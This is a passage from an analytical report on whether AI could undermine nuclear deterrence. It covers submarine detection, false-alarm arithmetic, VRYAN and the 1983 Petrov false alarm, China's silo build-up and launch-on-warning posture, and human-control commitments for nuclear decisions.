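Detection ranges vary widely. Stefanick reproduces Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide exit from the East China Sea. A SOSUS array on the seabed there would detect the general noise of a slow submarine at 5 to 52 kilometres, and an array towed behind a ship would detect it at 1 to 3 kilometres. Covering the strait would take three seabed arrays at the longest range and 25 at the shortest. Ranges may also be getting shorter. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) reports that warming seas are reducing them in most of the areas studied.

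Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find even a silent submarine. But because the sound has to travel out and back, the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can hear the echo. In the Yellow Sea, one kind of active sonar detects submarines at about 3.5 to 5 kilometres. A hunter in hostile waters would reveal its own position each time it used the sonar. A navy defending its own waters has less to fear from being heard, and can place the transmitters well away from the silent receivers.

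A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft can detect this distortion at about a kilometre, and some developers claim that new quantum sensors could detect it at six. In *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a bachelor's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Coy (2025) explains that the distortion weakens with the cube of distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive therefore has only about 2.2 times the range, and extending the range from one kilometre to six would require a sensor 216 times as sensitive. Natural magnetic noise would make detection at that range even harder.

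A moving submarine leaves turbulence and small temperature changes that may alter the waves above it, and satellite radar can sometimes detect the change. The effect is weakest when the submarine is slow and deep, which is how missile submarines patrol. A satellite laser could detect objects some way below the surface, but it would need about 2,000 powerful pulses a second to avoid missing a hull between pulses. It would also register anything else about ten metres across. Cloud blocks the laser, and covers the Taiwan Strait 50 to 80 per cent of the time.

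### What machine learning can add

AI's clearest use is separating a submarine's faint sound from background noise. In *From Signals to Evidence*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected a sonar processor to a language model that writes a report on the detections. They simulated 32 hydrophones and a sound source 3 to 25 kilometres away, then added background noise based partly on real ocean recordings. In the hardest tests, the source had a thousandth of the noise's power. The system detected all 1,440 targets and raised no false alarms in 288 recordings that contained no target.

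That result is impressive for faint signals, but it does not show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for an ocean search. A system that makes no errors in 288 attempts could still have a true error rate of up to about 1 per cent. The simulated sea and the possible target positions were also the same in training and testing. The system was poor at judging distance: its average error was 8.8 kilometres, while answering "7.5 kilometres" every time would have given an average error of 6.8 kilometres.

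Real recordings are scarcer than simulated ones. In *ONCship*, Cao, Zhang and Zhang (2026) assembled 4,521 hours of underwater sound off western Canada, and their best models identified the correct individual ship a little over half the time. They could label the recordings because ships broadcast their identity by radio, but missile submarines on patrol do not. Navies have secret recordings of each other's submarines, but an old recording can be misleading if the submarine has since been fitted with new machinery.

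A better model also cannot recover a signal that the recording does not contain. *Do bioacoustic foundation models hear through the noise?* (Jean-Labadye, Farrugia and colleagues, 2026) tested four models built for animal sounds on recordings from the southern Indian Ocean. The strength of the signal relative to the noise affected the results more than the choice of model did. This fits the finding of *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), a review of the technologies most often said to threaten submarines, that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual.

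Sensor fusion could reveal a submarine that is too quiet for any single array to detect. It works best when a computer combines the raw recordings before deciding whether they contain a target. A cable can carry these recordings ashore from a fixed array, but a submerged drone usually has to communicate by sound, which is slow and may be heard by an enemy. The drone can send a short report of its conclusion instead, but this discards faint evidence that might have revealed a submarine when combined with other recordings.

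AI could also plan the search by using years of past patrols to estimate where a submarine is likely to be. If it could safely exclude nine-tenths of an area, a 60-day search would take six days. But a crew can make such predictions much less useful by choosing its course at random.

### A thousand false contacts for ten submarines

Suppose an attacker divides the sea into a million cells, ten of which contain a submarine. Its sensors detect 99 per cent of the submarines and raise a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the empty cells. A single search then yields about 1,000 false contacts and ten real ones.

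The attacker can look again at the cells with contacts and keep only those that produce a second detection. If the second look is immediate and its errors are independent of the first look's errors, one false contact remains. In practice, a ship or aircraft needs time to arrive. Suppose each cell covers 3 square kilometres, the submarine moves at 10 km/h and the second look comes an hour after the first. The submarine could by then be in any of about 105 cells, so the attacker has to search all of them for every contact.

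| Looks | Real contacts left | Chance that all ten are still on the list | False contacts, immediate looks | False contacts, looks an hour apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 90% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 9.8 | 82% | 1 | 106 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 74% | 0.001 | 12 |

Each extra look removes false contacts but may also drop a real submarine from the list. A looser rule would keep any cell with at least two detections in three looks. With immediate, independent looks, that leaves about three false contacts and a 99.7 per cent chance of keeping all ten submarines. However, the attacker would have to search all million cells three times, instead of limiting the later looks to cells that produced a contact the first time.

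Reaching 1,000 contacts within an hour would also take hundreds of aircraft or drones. Repeated checks of the same contact may not be independent, because a wreck, a noisy fishing boat or a decoy can produce the same error every time. If 50 of the 1,000 false contacts are of this kind, repeating the test will not remove them. The attacker would need a different kind of sensor, such as a magnetic one, which has to come within about a kilometre of the contact.

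AI could greatly reduce the number of false contacts. If better software cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent without missing more submarines, the first search would yield 100 false contacts, and a second look an hour later would leave about one. This is possible only if the recordings contain enough information to distinguish submarines from false contacts. If they don't, making the software more sensitive increases both correct detections and false alarms.

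An attacker has to find the submarines and then keep track of all of them until it strikes. A tracking program connects successive contacts into a path, but it can connect false alarms just as easily. Stefanick points out that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking program fails even with unlimited computing power.

### Drones, batteries and trials at sea

In 2016 DARPA launched Sea Hunter, a 40-metre uncrewed ship designed to follow diesel-electric submarines for weeks at a time. It was to use active sonar, which reveals the sender's position, but this matters less for a ship that does not try to hide. Within three years it had sailed from California to Hawaii and back almost entirely without a crew. The voyage was an achievement in navigation, but it did not show that the ship could keep track of a nuclear submarine trying to escape. A surface ship that sends out loud pulses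 is also easy to find and sink, and the submarine's government would know from its presence that the boat was being followed.

Several navies and companies have since tested smaller and more numerous systems:

- In May 2025 the German company Helsing presented its SG-1 Fathom underwater drones and Lura, the AI tool that processes their data, as reported by Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones*.
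- In summer 2026 Lockheed Martin and the US Navy tried out an AI sonar system during RIMPAC, a large Pacific exercise. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) describes it as rapidly retrainable, which would help when a submarine's sound changes.
- In September 2026 six British robotic sailboats formed a line of hydrophones to detect and track underwater targets, according to Allison (2026), in *British robot sailboats test submarine picket line*.

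These trials show that navies can use AI and uncrewed vessels to hunt submarines. They are weak evidence that a disarming strike would succeed, because an exercise lasts a few weeks in a chosen area, while an attacker would have to track an entire fleet of submarines whose crews were trying hard to avoid detection.

An underwater drone's energy supply limits how long it can follow a submarine. Stefanick cites a study from China's Dalian Naval Academy in which a large drone with an improved hydrogen-oxygen power source could travel 560 kilometres at 19 km/h, or 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 km/h. At the lower speed it would run for about twelve and a half days, so following a submarine through a 75-day patrol would take six drones in succession, even without counting their journeys to and from the submarine.

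Endurance may be the easier limit to overcome. Horowitz's 2026 testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's Undersea Strategy*, describes two Chinese drone designs about 40 metres long with a range of 18,500 kilometres. The American Orca drone has a range of 12,000 kilometres. But long-range drones tend to use noisy diesel engines, and a small nuclear reactor would need the same expensive quieting as a submarine's.

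Communication is a harder problem, because a drone running low on energy has to signal another to take over, wherever the submarine has led it. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal each other over 10 kilometres and must be available anywhere in 10 million square kilometres of ocean. Spacing them 10 kilometres apart takes about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. If the signal carried only 5 kilometres, the number would be 400,000. Even a 10-kilometre range requires a sound loud enough for the submarine to hear, so its crew would know it was being followed. AI could help each drone steer and decide when to signal, but the signal would still have to be as loud.

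### The case for transparent oceans

Some researchers expect submarines to become detectable anyway. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues judged in *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University report, that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s and that countermeasures might not keep up. David Stupples of City St George's, University of London, argues that AI could make submarine hunting predictive rather than reactive, much as meteorology moved from observing the weather to forecasting it. Asia Times reports that he expects this by the mid-2030s.

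The argument is that AI could find submarines by continuously combining weak evidence from satellites, drones, seabed arrays and magnetic detectors. China's "Transparent Ocean" programme aims to build something like this. Horowitz describes five layers: seabed arrays joined by cable, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, satellites, and an AI system called the "Deep Blue Brain" that would combine the data. Most of it is still research and prototypes, and Horowitz thinks the difficulty of communicating underwater makes a transparent ocean unlikely.

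Chinese articles have claimed that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, doubt this, according to Asia Times. Even at that rate, at least one submarine would survive an attack on eight about a third of the time, assuming each submarine's survival is independent of the others'.

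Unlike Stupples, Stefanick judges that American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. One reason is that the search is inherently uncertain and easy to disrupt with noise and decoys. The other is that the same technology helps defenders sooner. A navy near its own coast can connect sensors to shore by cable, recharge its drones nearby and use active sonar freely, while the attacker has to work quietly and far from home. A surveillance system that covered an ocean would also be conspicuous, giving the other side years to prepare.

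The two sides disagree less about dates than it seems. Stefanick's twenty-year period, counted from 2025, ends in 2045, before the date in the Australian forecast. Only the forecast for the 2030s directly contradicts Stefanick, and current detection ranges and drone communications make that forecast hard to believe. Stefanick's argument is weaker against a sensing method nobody has discovered yet, though such a method would still have to work in bad weather and against decoys.

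James Johnson argues that states may also begin to fear that their submarines are vulnerable before the technology to detect them works. Horowitz notes that the Chinese navy's internal documents already describe its crewed submarines as highly vulnerable to American surveillance.

### American, Chinese and Russian patrol areas

American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Chinese and Russian boats mostly stay in seas near home, such as the South China Sea, the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Stefanick puts the Chinese and Russian patrol areas at roughly 3 million square kilometres each.

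Stefanick estimates how long a search of such an area would take by imagining ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines. Each missile submarine keeps to a separate zone of 600,000 square kilometres, and two attack submarines search each zone. Each attack submarine moves at 10 km/h and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, so a pair covers 400 square kilometres an hour. If the missile submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days.

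A moving submarine can enter water the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it by time t is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is 63 days. That chance reaches 95 per cent after about three times T, or roughly 180 days, when the chance of finding all five submarines is 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is only about 10 per cent. These figures favour the attacker because they assume no false alarms, no resistance and advance knowledge of each zone.

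The table extends the estimate to an American patrol area, assumed to be 30 million square kilometres. It also shows how many stationary sensors it would take to watch an entire patrol area at once, which is closer to what advocates of transparent oceans have in mind.

| | Chinese or Russian area | American area |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 3 million sq km | 30 million sq km |
| Time for ten hunters to have a 95% chance of finding each of five boats | About 6 months | About 5 years |
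| Sensors needed if each has a range of 10 km | About 11,500 | About 115,000 |
| Sensors needed if each has a range of 2 km | About 289,000 | About 2.9 million |

If AI helped factories make sensors very cheaply, deploying 11,500 of them would not be absurd. But a small, cheap sensor is unlikely to hear a quiet submarine at 10 kilometres, and the shorter range multiplies the number needed by 25. The sensors would also have to send their findings to the attacker from waters that the defender patrols.

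China and Russia rely on that defence to make up for their smaller patrol areas. Their aircraft and ships can chase an intruder, lay mines and play recordings of submarines as decoys. A hunter that searches for months risks being detected throughout. If the defender's sensors detect the hunter at three times the rate at which the hunter detects the submarine, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding first. A missile submarine can also lead a pursuer over a friendly sensor array. Shallow water and busy shipping add noise that makes passive sonar less reliable.

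The attacker's best option is therefore to follow each boat from port, as the US Navy did in the Cold War. James Fanell, a retired American naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the Navy had to do this with every Chinese missile patrol because it could not count on finding the boats once a crisis began. Following every patrol would tie up attack submarines that the United States would also need in a war over Taiwan. The operation would be hard to conceal near Chinese bases, and failing to follow even one boat could leave an American city exposed.

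### Fleets with one submarine at sea

Britain and France each have four missile submarines and normally keep at least one at sea. An attacker could destroy the boats in port with a few missiles, so it might have to find only one at sea. If it had a 50 per cent chance of tracking each boat, independently of the others, its chance of tracking all the boats at sea would be 25 per cent if there were two and 0.4 per cent if there were eight.

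A small fleet is also easier to attack. The attacker can concentrate its search forces near one or two known bases and doesn't have to coordinate attacks across several oceans. Moderate improvements in detection could therefore threaten a British patrol long before they threatened the American fleet. Britain is more exposed than France because France also has nuclear missiles on aircraft.

In this example, sending a second boat to sea in a crisis would halve the attacker's chance of success, as would making the first boat half as likely to be tracked. The second boat would help less if the attacker had discovered a flaw common to the whole class, such as a distinctive sound from one pump, because it would make the same sound.

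## Early warning, false alarms and the pressure to launch first

A state that doubts it can hide its missiles can still use them if it fires before the enemy's warheads land. This policy, called launch on warning, works only if sensors detect the attack in time and leaders believe the warning. Tactical warning is the detection of missiles already in flight. Strategic warning, which may come days earlier, is evidence that an enemy is preparing to attack, such as launchers leaving their garrisons. Good tactical warning makes a first strike less attractive to an attacker, but strategic warning can tempt the state that receives it to strike first.

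### How warning can deter a strike or provoke one

Suppose the 200 silos in the earlier example hold all of a country's nuclear missiles. An attacker that fires three warheads at each silo has an 82 per cent chance of destroying every missile if the defender doesn't launch any first. By the break-even formula, the prize then has to be worth only 0.22 times the damage from retaliation. If the attacker thinks there is an even chance that the defender will launch on warning, the chance of success falls to 41 per cent and the required prize rises to 1.44 times the damage. A warning system can therefore deter an attack even if nobody is sure that it works.

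Launch on warning creates a risk of launching by mistake. If a serious false alarm occurs once every ten years and leaders act on one in a hundred, the chance of an accidental launch is 0.1 per cent a year, or about 5 per cent over 50 years. If leaders came to trust the warning system more and acted on one false alarm in twenty, the 50-year chance would be 22 per cent. Launch on warning makes a country safer only if it reduces the risk of a deliberate attack by more than it increases the risk of an accidental launch. A country whose submarines would survive an attack gains little from launching on warning.

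Strategic warning is harder to interpret. Suppose a leader in a crisis puts the chance of an enemy attack at 5 per cent, and satellites then show the enemy's launchers leaving their garrisons. A state about to attack would disperse its launchers perhaps nine times in ten, but a state that feared an attack might do the same. If frightened states disperse in six crises out of ten, the sighting raises the chance of an attack only to 7 per cent. If the leader believes they disperse in one crisis out of ten, the chance rises to 32 per cent. This exceeds the critical risk of 29 per cent in the earlier example, where a strike had about an even chance of disarming the enemy, so the leader would do better to strike first.

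AI could help a leader detect another state dispersing its launchers more quickly and reliably. But the leader could not learn from it how often frightened states disperse their launchers, because there have been too few nuclear crises to measure this.

### What VRYAN measured

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer model called VRYAN to warn of an American attack. The name comes from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released it in 2015.

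The program compared Soviet with American power, using about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data. Soviet specialists had chosen the items by asking which factors mattered most in the Second World War. American power was fixed at 100. Soviet leaders considered a score of 60 safe for their country and would have preferred 70, but by 1984 it had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the armed forces were to tell the political leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. One source told American intelligence that the Soviet Union would then attack first within weeks.

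The KGB wanted warning of an attack, but the score measured Soviet strength relative to the United States, because the designers had assumed that the United States would attack once it was strong enough. A stagnating Soviet economy could therefore raise the apparent risk of war even if nobody in Washington was planning one.

KGB officers abroad looked for signs of preparations for war by counting lit windows and parked cars at government ministries and monitoring blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, recalled that Moscow expected the price paid to blood donors to rise before a war, unaware that British donors are unpaid. A KGB list from 1984 contained 292 such indicators. If each had a 5 per cent chance of looking abnormal in a given week for innocent reasons, about 15 would do so in an average week.

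Gordievsky said the officers in London did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported the signs because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

Modern AI could follow far more than 292 indicators and would be better at learning what a normal week looks like, so it would filter out many coincidences. But it would have no examples of the weeks before a nuclear attack, so people would still have to decide which signs count. If they started from the KGB's assumption about American intentions, the system would have the same bias, even with more data.

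VRYAN is weaker evidence that such a program can cause a war. The Soviet Union did not attack, and historians disagree about how seriously its leaders took the war scare. Soviet leaders also had more concrete reasons to worry, including the American Pershing II missiles that arrived in West Germany in late 1983 and could reach Soviet targets in about ten minutes.

### The false alarm of September 1983

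Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's Oko satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile. Four more alerts followed within minutes. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the command centre near Moscow, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

The satellites detected missiles by the heat of their exhaust. They viewed the American missile fields from a shallow angle so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of bright clouds. That night the sun, a satellite and a missile field happened to line up so that sunlight glinted off high clouds into the sensor, and the software misidentified the glints as exhaust flames.

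Petrov had several reasons for doubting the alarm. He had learned to expect a massive attack, and it made no sense to start a nuclear war with five missiles. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Operators watching the satellite's visible-light picture could not see a missile. Ground radar would have shown whether missiles were coming, but only once they rose above the horizon, and Petrov reported a malfunction before then. He later said he had been only about half sure that the alarm was false.

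A warning that shows only a few missiles can be strong evidence of a sensor fault. If one real attack in a hundred would begin with about five missiles, and half of all sensor faults would show about that many, then seeing five multiplies the odds of a fault rather than an attack by 50. The evidence would be much weaker for a state with a small arsenal or a single vulnerable command centre, because a real attack on it might begin with only a few missiles.

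Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may overstate the danger, since Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors would have had a few minutes to see whether the radars confirmed the report. But they were already afraid of a surprise attack, and an officer's confirmation would have made the report more credible to them.

AI might have prevented the alarm or made it worse. Software that compared the infrared signal with the visible picture and the position of the sun could have flagged the glint. Soviet engineers later added a similar cross-check, using a satellite in a different orbit. But earlier recordings might not have included that alignment of sun and cloud, and software trained only on them could have reported five launches with high confidence. Horowitz worries that a future officer used to an excellent system would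 be less inclined than Petrov to doubt it, or that a government would decide it no longer needed the officer.

### China's silos and warning sensors

China long planned to retaliate slowly. It kept its warheads in storage and promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which meant absorbing an attack and firing back with whatever survived. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China has built some 320 silos in three desert fields since 2020. The silos are for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles, which crews do not have to fuel before launch.

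Zhang puts China's arsenal at about 290 warheads in 2019 and 620 now. The Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was lower, at 200. In its latest annual report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon said the stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because production had slowed (Breaking Defense, 2025), but it still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

China's warning sensors have also improved. Erickson (2025), summarising the same Pentagon report, writes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command centre in three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the attack while the missiles are still thousands of kilometres away. China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession,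 as it would have to do if it launched on warning.

The Pentagon calls a Chinese launch-on-warning posture "early warning counterstrike". In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) judges that China is probably adopting it, but is unsure how much authority leaders would delegate or how they would verify a warning. The Chinese government has not confirmed it. Its November 2025 white paper mentions better early warning and "rapid response", but this falls short of the Pentagon's claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. Launching on warning need not break China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, since the enemy would already have fired. Chinese military textbooks have implied this since 2013.

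China's storage of warheads apart from its missiles is a reason to doubt that its launch-on-warning posture is fully in place. A missile cannot be launched in retaliation at a few minutes' notice if its warhead is in a depot. By one rough estimate, China had only about 34 warheads on its missiles in January 2026. If that is right, most of the loaded silos contain missiles without warheads, and China could launch those missiles on warning only after crews had fitted the warheads during a crisis. American satellites might detect the convoys carrying the warheads, and American leaders would then have to decide whether China was protecting itself or preparing to attack.

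### Whether fear of AI explains the build-up

According to Zhang, China's leaders have always shaped their nuclear force around the country they saw as their main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and the force could barely reach the United States. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main enemy, and they settled the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015–16. Above all, they worried that American counterforce weapons would destroy most of their missiles and that missile defences would stop the rest.

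The choice to build silos fits this account. Silos are easy to find, so they make sense for a state that expects to launch quickly or wants to make an attacker use up warheads. An attacker that could not tell which of the 320 silos were loaded would have to hit them all. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that the United States has deployed.

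Cheng's survey of the research includes several other explanations for China's nuclear buildup. Some analysts think China wants to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, or that President Xi Jinping sees a large arsenal as part of being a great power. Others point to politics inside China, where a small, loyal circle around Xi has narrowed debate about nuclear policy. These explanations are compatible with fear of counterforce, and they help explain why the force is still growing when a smaller one might be enough for retaliation.

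The best evidence for AI as a cause is recent and comes from Chinese military researchers, who warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a review of more than 100 Chinese studies by Chris Buckley of The New York Times. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut American nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

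That saving would matter most against moving launchers and much less against silos, whose positions an attacker can study for years.

The studies show that the fear exists among Chinese specialists, but not that it caused the build-up, because the leadership had settled the scale of the force by 2016. American officials were already talking about war at "machine speed" in December 2015, so Chinese planners may have had AI in mind, but Zhang emphasises missile defence and counterforce in general. Cheng also warns that published military writing may not reflect what the leaders think. And anyone who searches for studies about AI and nuclear weapons will naturally find authors who consider the subject important.

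Fear of counterforce therefore explains the silos and warning satellites well, and AI is at most a small part of that explanation. AI may have more influence on what China does next. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told The New York Times that Beijing believes AI will make it much harder for its missiles to survive. If so, Chinese leaders have a stronger reason to fit the stored warheads to their missiles and rely on quick launch. *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (Zhao, 2026) attributes the tension between China and the United States more to widening gaps in perception than to deliberate strategy. American planners may therefore not realise how threatening their software looks to Beijing.

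China would have less need to launch on warning if its leaders came to trust their submarines to retaliate later. On 6 July 2026 one of these submarines fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific, as Kristensen and colleagues report. But the submarines patrol small areas near home, where AI may one day make them easier to find.

### AI in warning systems now

American warning systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, and operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes several efforts to add AI. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans a system that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and point out connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false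 missile tracks. AI could also spot odd sensor readings that indicate a broken instrument, a common cause of past false alarms.

Writers disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He expects AI to enter through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, so leaders may not know it has shaped what they see. Scharre and Depp write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although some AI is going into the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. By contrast, the Arms Control Association's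 *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to integrate AI tools into nuclear command. Scharre and Depp's account is more specific than the Association's.

Horowitz shares James Johnson's concern about training warning software on simulated data, and adds that such training makes hidden flaws more likely. The problem is less serious for recognising missiles than for recognising attacks. Satellites record missile tests, space launches and wartime launches such as Iran's, so software can learn from real examples what a rising missile looks like. But it cannot learn from these examples how a nuclear war would begin, or whether five missiles are an attack, an accident or a test. Simulations of those situations can include only the attacks and faults that their designers have thought of.

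Horowitz also gives the main argument in favour, that faster recognition leaves leaders more time to think. How much time depends on where the missile comes from. The table assumes that an alert reaches Chinese commanders four minutes after launch and that their crews need five minutes to fire once ordered, about as long as American crews are said to need. The last row assumes that AI cuts the four minutes to two and a half.

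| Minutes | Missile fired from the United States | Missile fired from a submarine 4,000 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 14 |
| Time left to decide, alert after 4 minutes | 21 | 5 |
| Time left to decide, alert after 2.5 minutes | 22.5 | 6.5 |

An extra minute and a half makes little difference to a leader who has 21 minutes, but it gives 30 per cent more time to one who has five. AI probably cannot save much more than that, because the satellites need up to 90 seconds to detect the missile. It might help more by ruling out a false alarm early, so that nobody has to wake the leader.

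Leaders would benefit from the time AI saves in detecting missiles only if they used it to check the warning. A government could instead use faster detection to justify a launch-on-warning policy that had previously seemed too rushed to be practical. According to Horowitz, leaders may also adopt launch on warning, or authorize officers in advance to fire, if AI speeds up conventional war and they fear losing command of their forces before they can make a decision. The few minutes saved in detection would then not make up for the added haste.

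### States that doubt their second strike

Horowitz's main argument is that states unsure of their second-strike capability take greater risks with automation. The Soviet Perimeter system illustrates this reasoning, although it did not use AI. Accounts of the system differ, and it is unclear whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. By most accounts, sensors looked for signs of a nuclear attack, and the system then tried to reach the General Staff. If nobody answered, it passed launch authority to officers at a command post, who could fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to the missile forces.

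Perimeter could have caused a catastrophe if its sensors and communications had failed at the same time, but it could also have reduced the pressure to launch on warning. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that leaders who knew retaliation would follow even if they died could wait to see whether an alarm was real. On that view, automating retaliation after an attack is less dangerous than automating the response to a warning.

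The Soviet case also suggests that Horowitz's proposition needs refining. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many of which would have survived an attack, but its leaders worried about the command network. A state can therefore be confident in its weapons and still want automation because it doubts that anyone will be left to give the order.

Recent evidence is suggestive but limited. Russia, which is weaker than the United States in conventional forces, has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States, which is confident in its submarines, chose to keep a crew in its new B-21 bomber. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation tempting.

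Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, however, and Horowitz argues separately that autocrats may favour automation because they distrust their own soldiers. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in those countries, so these cases can't show which is right. Both also predict that China would favour automation, since it is an autocracy that has long doubted its second-strike capability, yet it has publicly accepted human control over nuclear use. This is some evidence against both explanations, unless the promise turns out to mean little in practice.

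AI surveillance could raise the risk of nuclear war without making a disarming strike feasible. Better tracking could make a rival less confident that its hidden weapons would survive a first strike, and the rival might respond by automating more of its warning and launch procedures. A false alarm would then be more likely to end in a launch.

### Human-control commitments and fail-safe reviews

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in a non-binding statement that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in a 2022 paper for the United Nations.

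The 2022 wording goes further in one respect by promising human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, which could cover the analysis of warning data as well as the launch order. But Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The same language appeared in a draft of the American declaration on responsible military AI, though the final version, which 60 countries have since endorsed, leaves out nuclear weapons.

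Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that governments have found it easy to disavow machines that launch missiles by themselves, but have made no formal commitments. The Arms Control Association calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to account. A president with five minutes to decide and an AI assessment that nobody can check may have little control, despite being in the loop.

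Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, proposes another safeguard, the fail-safe review, which is a thorough, independent and regular examination of a country's nuclear systems to make accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use less likely. The organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI undermines assumptions on which earlier reviews may have relied, such as that systems behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Such a review could have examined why VRYAN equated weakness with danger, or what Oko's sensors would record when the sun was low behind the clouds. Each country can carry one out without an agreement, though its rivals would have to take the results on trust.

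The table compares how far each measure reaches.

| Measure | Decision to launch | Warning of an attack | Tracking a rival's weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement | Requires human control | Not covered | Not covered |
| American, British and French paper of 2022 | Requires human control | Arguably covered | Covered only where it informs a nuclear decision |
| Fail-safe review | Looks for ways to launch by mistake | Looks for errors and misplaced trust | May find errors, but doesn't limit tracking |

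None of these measures stops a state from using AI to find another's launchers and submarines. Horowitz notes that countries could keep humans in charge of launch while using AI for "surveillance of the nuclear capabilities of other states". A tracking system that worked perfectly would pass a fail-safe review, but its success would frighten the rival.

Human control could still make a disarming strike harder by slowing it down. In the earlier example, 19 warheads were enough for each moving launcher if analysis and decision together took one minute. If the president took ten more minutes to approve the strike, the launcher could drive farther and the attacker would need 53. But a president could approve the whole operation in advance and let software update the targets while the missiles were in the air. This would meet the Biden–Xi statement's requirement that a human decide to use nuclear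 weapons, without delaying the strike.

Limiting the surveillance itself would be difficult, because governments also use the satellites that find launchers to track conventional forces and to reassure themselves that a rival's missiles are still in their garrisons. Limits on radar satellites or on submarines near patrol areas would be easier to check than a limit on AI, because a state can count a rival's satellites and watch for its submarines but cannot see what software the rival runs on its images. The Arms Control Association proposes that nuclear states move away from prompt launch, which would give leaders more time to discover a false alarm, but a state that fears for its hidden weapons is the least likely to accept this.

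## Attacks on command networks and defences against surviving missiles

An attacker that missed some launchers or submarines could still avoid retaliation by stopping the order to fire from reaching their crews, or by shooting down the missiles they launched. Both methods depend heavily on software, so AI might help with them even if it could not find every hidden weapon.

### The layers of a command network

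In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. As Hays explains in *On the Precipice* (2026), the command network has to warn the president of an attack, connect the president with advisers, revise war plans, deliver the order and direct the forces that carry it out. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the network consists of more than 150 systems, including infrared satellites, radars, detectors of nuclear explosions, command centres and communication links.

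| Layer | What an attacker could do | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Kill them or cut them off | Successors, or instructions written in advance |
| Command posts | Bomb them | Deep bunkers, and command posts on vehicles and aircraft |
| Communications | Jam or hack the links, or destroy satellites | Several networks with different frequencies and software |
| Crews | Keep the order from reaching them | Procedures for retaliating without a new order |

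Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so better tracking would not help an attacker destroy them. AI might make command posts on vehicles and aircraft easier to track, although the curve of the Earth hides aircraft from distant radars.

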